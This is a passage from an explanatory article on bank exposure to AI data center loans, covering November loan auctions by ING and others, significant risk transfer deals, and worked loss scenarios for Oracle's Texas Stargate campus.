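| New Mexico | $18 billion | SMBC, MUFG, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Santander, Jefferies, ING and others |
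| Michigan | About $14 billion | Pimco, with about $10 billion |
| Abilene | $9.6 billion | JPMorgan underwrote both loans; the current holders aren't public |

A banker told Octus that the New Mexico lenders also included regional banks, some focused on data centers and others on real estate.

The amount of debt each bank still holds is private, and JPMorgan's share is the most important missing number. JPMorgan's exposure to data centers also extends well beyond Oracle. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America among the industry's biggest backers.

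The banks sold the Michigan debt through a private placement, a sale to one or a few institutions without a public offering. By April 9, 2026, Pimco was trying to resell part of the $14 billion, according to *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026). Later reporting put Pimco's purchase at about $10 billion, so it may have found buyers for the rest, or the two reports may have counted differently. Pimco mostly invests other people's money, so its clients would bear most of any loss.

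Some banks now plan how to pass their loans on to other investors before they lend. In August a group led by Morgan Stanley was planning to refinance $15 billion of debt for a Texas data center leased to Anthropic by selling bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the loans. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the bonds would probably get a junk rating even though Google was guaranteeing Anthropic's rent, because the guarantee starts only when the building is finished. The bondholders would therefore take on the same kind of construction risk that banks are carrying at the Vantage campuses.

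### The November sales

On November 5 Bloomberg reported that someone was auctioning a dozen data center loans worth about $500 million. An updated story named the Dutch bank ING as the seller, which ING hadn't confirmed. The auction was a "bids wanted in competition", in which a seller posts a list of loans and buyers submit sealed prices by a deadline. Ehsan explains that banks usually sell loans quietly and one at a time. 龙 calls this one of the first such auctions made up only of data center debt.

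Bids of at least $10 million were due on November 19, according to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026). The debt for sale included a $25 million share of the New Mexico loan and debt of three data center operators, CyrusOne, EdgeConneX and Vantage. The reports don't identify the Vantage campuses, which could be in Texas, Wisconsin or neither.

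ING hasn't published the results. Sellers rarely do, because the loans are private and other holders would use the prices to value their own.

The French bank Société Générale, an early underwriter of the Texas loan, included debt from the two Stargate campuses in its sale. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times story, says that bidders and dealers were still quoting the Texas and Wisconsin loans above 90 cents on the dollar. It put the likely price of the New Mexico loan at about 85 cents, down from 89–91 cents in September.

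A completed sale supports the lower price. HSBC got about 85 cents on the dollar for a $300 million position in an Oracle Stargate site, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. That would be a loss of about $45 million. EconoTimes doesn't name the site or its source, but the price suggests it is the one in New Mexico.

None of this shows that the loans are impaired, meaning that the bank no longer expects full repayment. Banks also sell loans to free up capital or get back under an exposure limit, and many tidy their balance sheets before year-end. People familiar with the November sales told the Financial Times that the sales were mainly portfolio management. They had been under way for months, but banks sped them up after the Democrats won the midterm elections because they feared tighter rules on data centers.

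The portfolio management explanation is plausible, but it's also what a seller would want buyers to believe. If Société Générale sold $300 million of loans at 92 cents on the dollar, it would lose $24 million, partly offset by its underwriting fees. If it had to hold capital equal to a tenth of the loans, the sale would free only $30 million. That is an expensive way to free capital, so the bank probably also needed room under an exposure limit or thought the price might fall further.

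Buyers can offer 92 cents on the dollar for a loan they expect to be repaid in full, because the discount raises their return. If the borrower repays a fully drawn Vantage loan in late 2029, someone who buys at that price will earn about 9.7% a year. Oracle's own notes due that year pay 7%. At a 7% yield the loan would be worth almost 99 cents, so most of the discount must come from something other than Oracle's credit as bond investors see it. Buyers probably want a higher return for the risk that Vantage finishes late or can't refinance, and for owning a loan that is hard to resell.

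### Keeping the loan and selling the risk

A bank that doesn't want to sell at 92 cents on the dollar can use a significant risk transfer (SRT), in which it keeps the loans and pays investors to bear some of the losses. Investors usually cover 5% to 15% of a portfolio and can earn more than 10% a year, according to *Santander and Goldman Sachs Are Preparing New Significant Risk Transfer Deals* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net.

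Suppose a bank has $1 billion of data center loans.

1. The bank and a credit fund agree that the fund will cover the first $100 million of losses. The borrowers still deal only with the bank.
2. The fund pays in $100 million at the start, so the bank doesn't have to trust it to find the money later.
3. The bank pays the fund 11% a year, or $11 million. If the $100 million earns 4% in the meantime, the net cost to the bank is $7 million, out of the $25 million it earns from a margin of 2.5 points.
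4. If loans default, the bank takes its losses out of the $100 million. The fund gets back whatever is left when the deal ends.
5. The bank bears any losses above $100 million.

| Losses on the loans | The fund loses | The bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |

The bank does this mainly to reduce the capital it needs. Before the deal, it might have to hold $100 million against the loans. Afterward, regulators might let it hold $18 million, which is 2% of the $900 million that the fund doesn't cover. The other $82 million could support $820 million of new loans.

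Most risk transfers cover hundreds of ordinary corporate loans, so one default barely matters. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital told the Financial Times that he considers data center portfolios riskier because there are few operators, the loans are concentrated, and construction can fail or run far over budget (as retold by The Decoder).

If the $1 billion in the example consists of 500 loans of $2 million and three of them lose 40%, the fund loses $2.4 million. If it consists of ten loans of $100 million and three with the same tenant lose 40%, the losses are $120 million. The fund loses all its money and the bank loses the remaining $20 million. An investor who understands this will ask for a higher return, or refuse to cover more than one or two loans that depend on Oracle.

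Several banks, including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC, looked for such investors in the spring. Matthew Moniot of the hedge fund firm Man Group said the sums were so large that banks quickly started "choking". In September HSBC was in early talks about a risk-transfer deal covering more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026). In late November EconoTimes reported that JPMorgan and Citi were seeking deals on AI loans, and that the Spanish bank BBVA was discussing one that would include about $547 million of data center loans.

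BBVA's approach may be the easiest to sell. Only about a quarter of its portfolio would be data center loans, and the rest would be other project finance loans. That mix should make Benhamou's objection less serious.

The reports describe talks and plans rather than completed deals. Even a completed deal might not remove all the risk from the banking system. If the credit fund borrowed half its $100 million from another bank and lost everything, that bank could lose money too.

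### If Oracle stopped paying in Texas

The losses are easiest to work out for Frontier, the Texas campus, because the amount of equity is public. The original plan was to fund it with $3 billion of equity and $22 billion of loans. If Oracle stopped paying after the campus was finished under that plan, the lenders would take over the project company and either sell the campus or find a new tenant.

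| Value of the campus as a share of its cost | Value | Owners' loss | Lenders' loss | Lenders get back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22.5 billion | $2.5 billion | None | 100 cents on the dollar |
| 70% | $17.5 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion | 80 cents |
| 50% | $12.5 billion | $3 billion | $9.5 billion | 57 cents |

If the loan were its later size of $23.25 billion and the equity stayed the same, the lenders would lose about $4.9 billion in the 70% case and $10.1 billion in the 50% case.

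Interest keeps adding up while the lenders look for a buyer. At about 6.5%, unpaid interest comes to roughly $120 million a month, which would use up the $500 million left over in the first row, the 90% case, in about four months, even without legal fees or repairs.

A default during construction would be harder to handle. Suppose Vantage had spent $14 billion, with $3 billion from its owners and $11 billion from lenders, and the unfinished site would sell for $7 billion. The lenders would lose $4 billion if they sold it immediately. Finishing the campus would cost them another $11 billion, bringing their total to $22 billion. If the finished campus would be worth $22.5 billion, finishing it would recover all their money. If it would be worth only $17.5 billion, they would lose $4.5 billion, slightly more than by selling the unfinished site.

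The lenders might also recover something from Oracle for breaking the lease. If Oracle were bankrupt, US law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. For a lease with 15 years left, that is about two and a quarter years' rent.

Oracle's rent is not public, but at the market rate implied by Vantage's Arizona leases, Frontier would earn about $1.85 billion a year. The claim would then be about $4.2 billion. A recovery of 40 cents on the dollar would bring in $1.7 billion and cut the lenders' loss in the 70% case from $4.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

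A bankrupt tenant can also keep a lease it wants if it catches up on missed rent and keeps paying. Oracle would have strong reason to keep a campus full of chips that customers were paying to use. **The lenders' worst case is a campus that has lost both its tenant and its customers**, which is most likely when few other companies want the campus.

### What would the campus be worth?

The 50% and 70% cases seem realistic given construction costs. Kohli and colleagues estimate that building a shell of Frontier's size elsewhere would cost about $11 billion to $20 billion, or 45% to 78% of what Frontier's shell costs.

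A buyer might pay more than that for Frontier's power connection, but only if the electricity were available right away. New Mexico shows how quickly a loan's price can fall without a power supply.

Texas politics could raise or lower the value of a campus. If the state stopped approving new campuses, as Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has proposed, finished ones would become scarcer and probably more valuable. If it stopped work on existing sites, the lenders could be left with buildings they weren't allowed to complete.

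Because Frontier has ten buildings, the lenders could look for several tenants and start collecting rent before the campus was full. But a lower rent might not cover the interest. At the market rate used above, 70% of the rent would be about $1.3 billion a year, less than the $1.4 billion of interest on $22 billion of debt.

The new tenants would also have to bring their own chips, because the lenders have no claim on Oracle's. Oracle now lets customers provide hardware, so some of the chips may belong to them. That could help the lenders, because a customer with billions of dollars of chips in a building would want the power to stay on and might offer to take over the lease.

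### Could the banks absorb it?

JPMorgan had about $300 billion of tier 1 capital in 2025 and earns more than $50 billion a year. If it held the entire Texas loan and the campus lost half its value, it would lose $9.5 billion, or about 3% of that capital. It has sold much of the loan, so its actual loss would be much smaller.

If lenders lost the same 43% on all $80 billion of debt for Oracle's Stargate sites, they would lose about $34 billion. That is an extreme assumption, since Abilene's owners put in much more equity and most of that campus is finished. Dozens of lenders would share the loss, and Pimco's clients would bear a large part of it.

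Smaller banks have less room to absorb losses. The hypothetical regional bank in the discussion of exposure limits had $20 billion of capital and $1.6 billion of loans that depended on Oracle. A 43% loss on those loans would cost it nearly $700 million, or about 3.5% of its capital. That would ruin a year's results, but the bank wouldn't fail unless other loans went bad at the same time.

Oracle would be most likely to fail after a collapse in demand for AI computing, which would also hurt other data centers and their suppliers. At the pace JPMorgan expects, AI and data center deals will total $1.5 trillion over five years. If lenders lost a fifth of that, roughly the loss in Frontier's 70% case, they would lose $300 billion. A loss that large could do serious damage, even though insurers, pension funds and bond funds would bear much of it and it would probably take years to appear.

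### What officials have said

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank both began reviews in 2026 of how much banks have lent to data centers, according to 星島日報. In a review, regulators can make each bank disclose what it holds and then add up the loans that depend on the same tenant, which gives them a total the public doesn't have. Starting a review doesn't mean they have found that banks are in danger.

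The Bank of England has also warned that large cloud companies could have more than $4 trillion of exposure to AI, EconoTimes reports. That is about fifty times the debt on Oracle's Stargate sites, but it covers the cloud companies' exposure, not what banks could lose.

In August, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission made this kind of debt easier to sell by agreeing that data center securitizations fall outside a rule introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. That rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, generally requires firms that turn loans into securities to keep 5% of the risk, so that they care about the quality of what they sell. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) reports that lawyers think sponsors can now hold less equity, though the staff letter has no legal force.

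There is less reason to worry about the Oracle loans than about AI debt in general. The Oracle loans are small compared with the capital of the largest banks, spread across many lenders, and secured by buildings. Banks are also finding buyers at 85 cents on the dollar or more, which suggests that they can still sell at a bearable loss. Local protests haven't made the biggest lenders slow down, according to Crosman, though these lenders are changing how they manage the risk.

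The concern is that many of these loans could go bad together. On November 5, the day the ING auction became public, the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index fell by more than 6%, losing about $2.3 trillion in market value, and junk bonds tied to data center developers also fell. The one-day loss in the index was about 240 times what Frontier's lenders would lose in the 50% case. Shareholders can absorb such a fall without anyone defaulting, but it makes it harder for Oracle and OpenAI to raise money for the rent.

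Large banks are still keen to lend. BNN Bloomberg's *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026) describes them as wanting to profit from the infrastructure boom without being hurt if returns disappoint. Risk transfers serve that purpose, and JPMorgan and Citi want them so they can make more AI loans. If they make those loans, their total lending to data centers could keep growing even as investors take on part of the risk.
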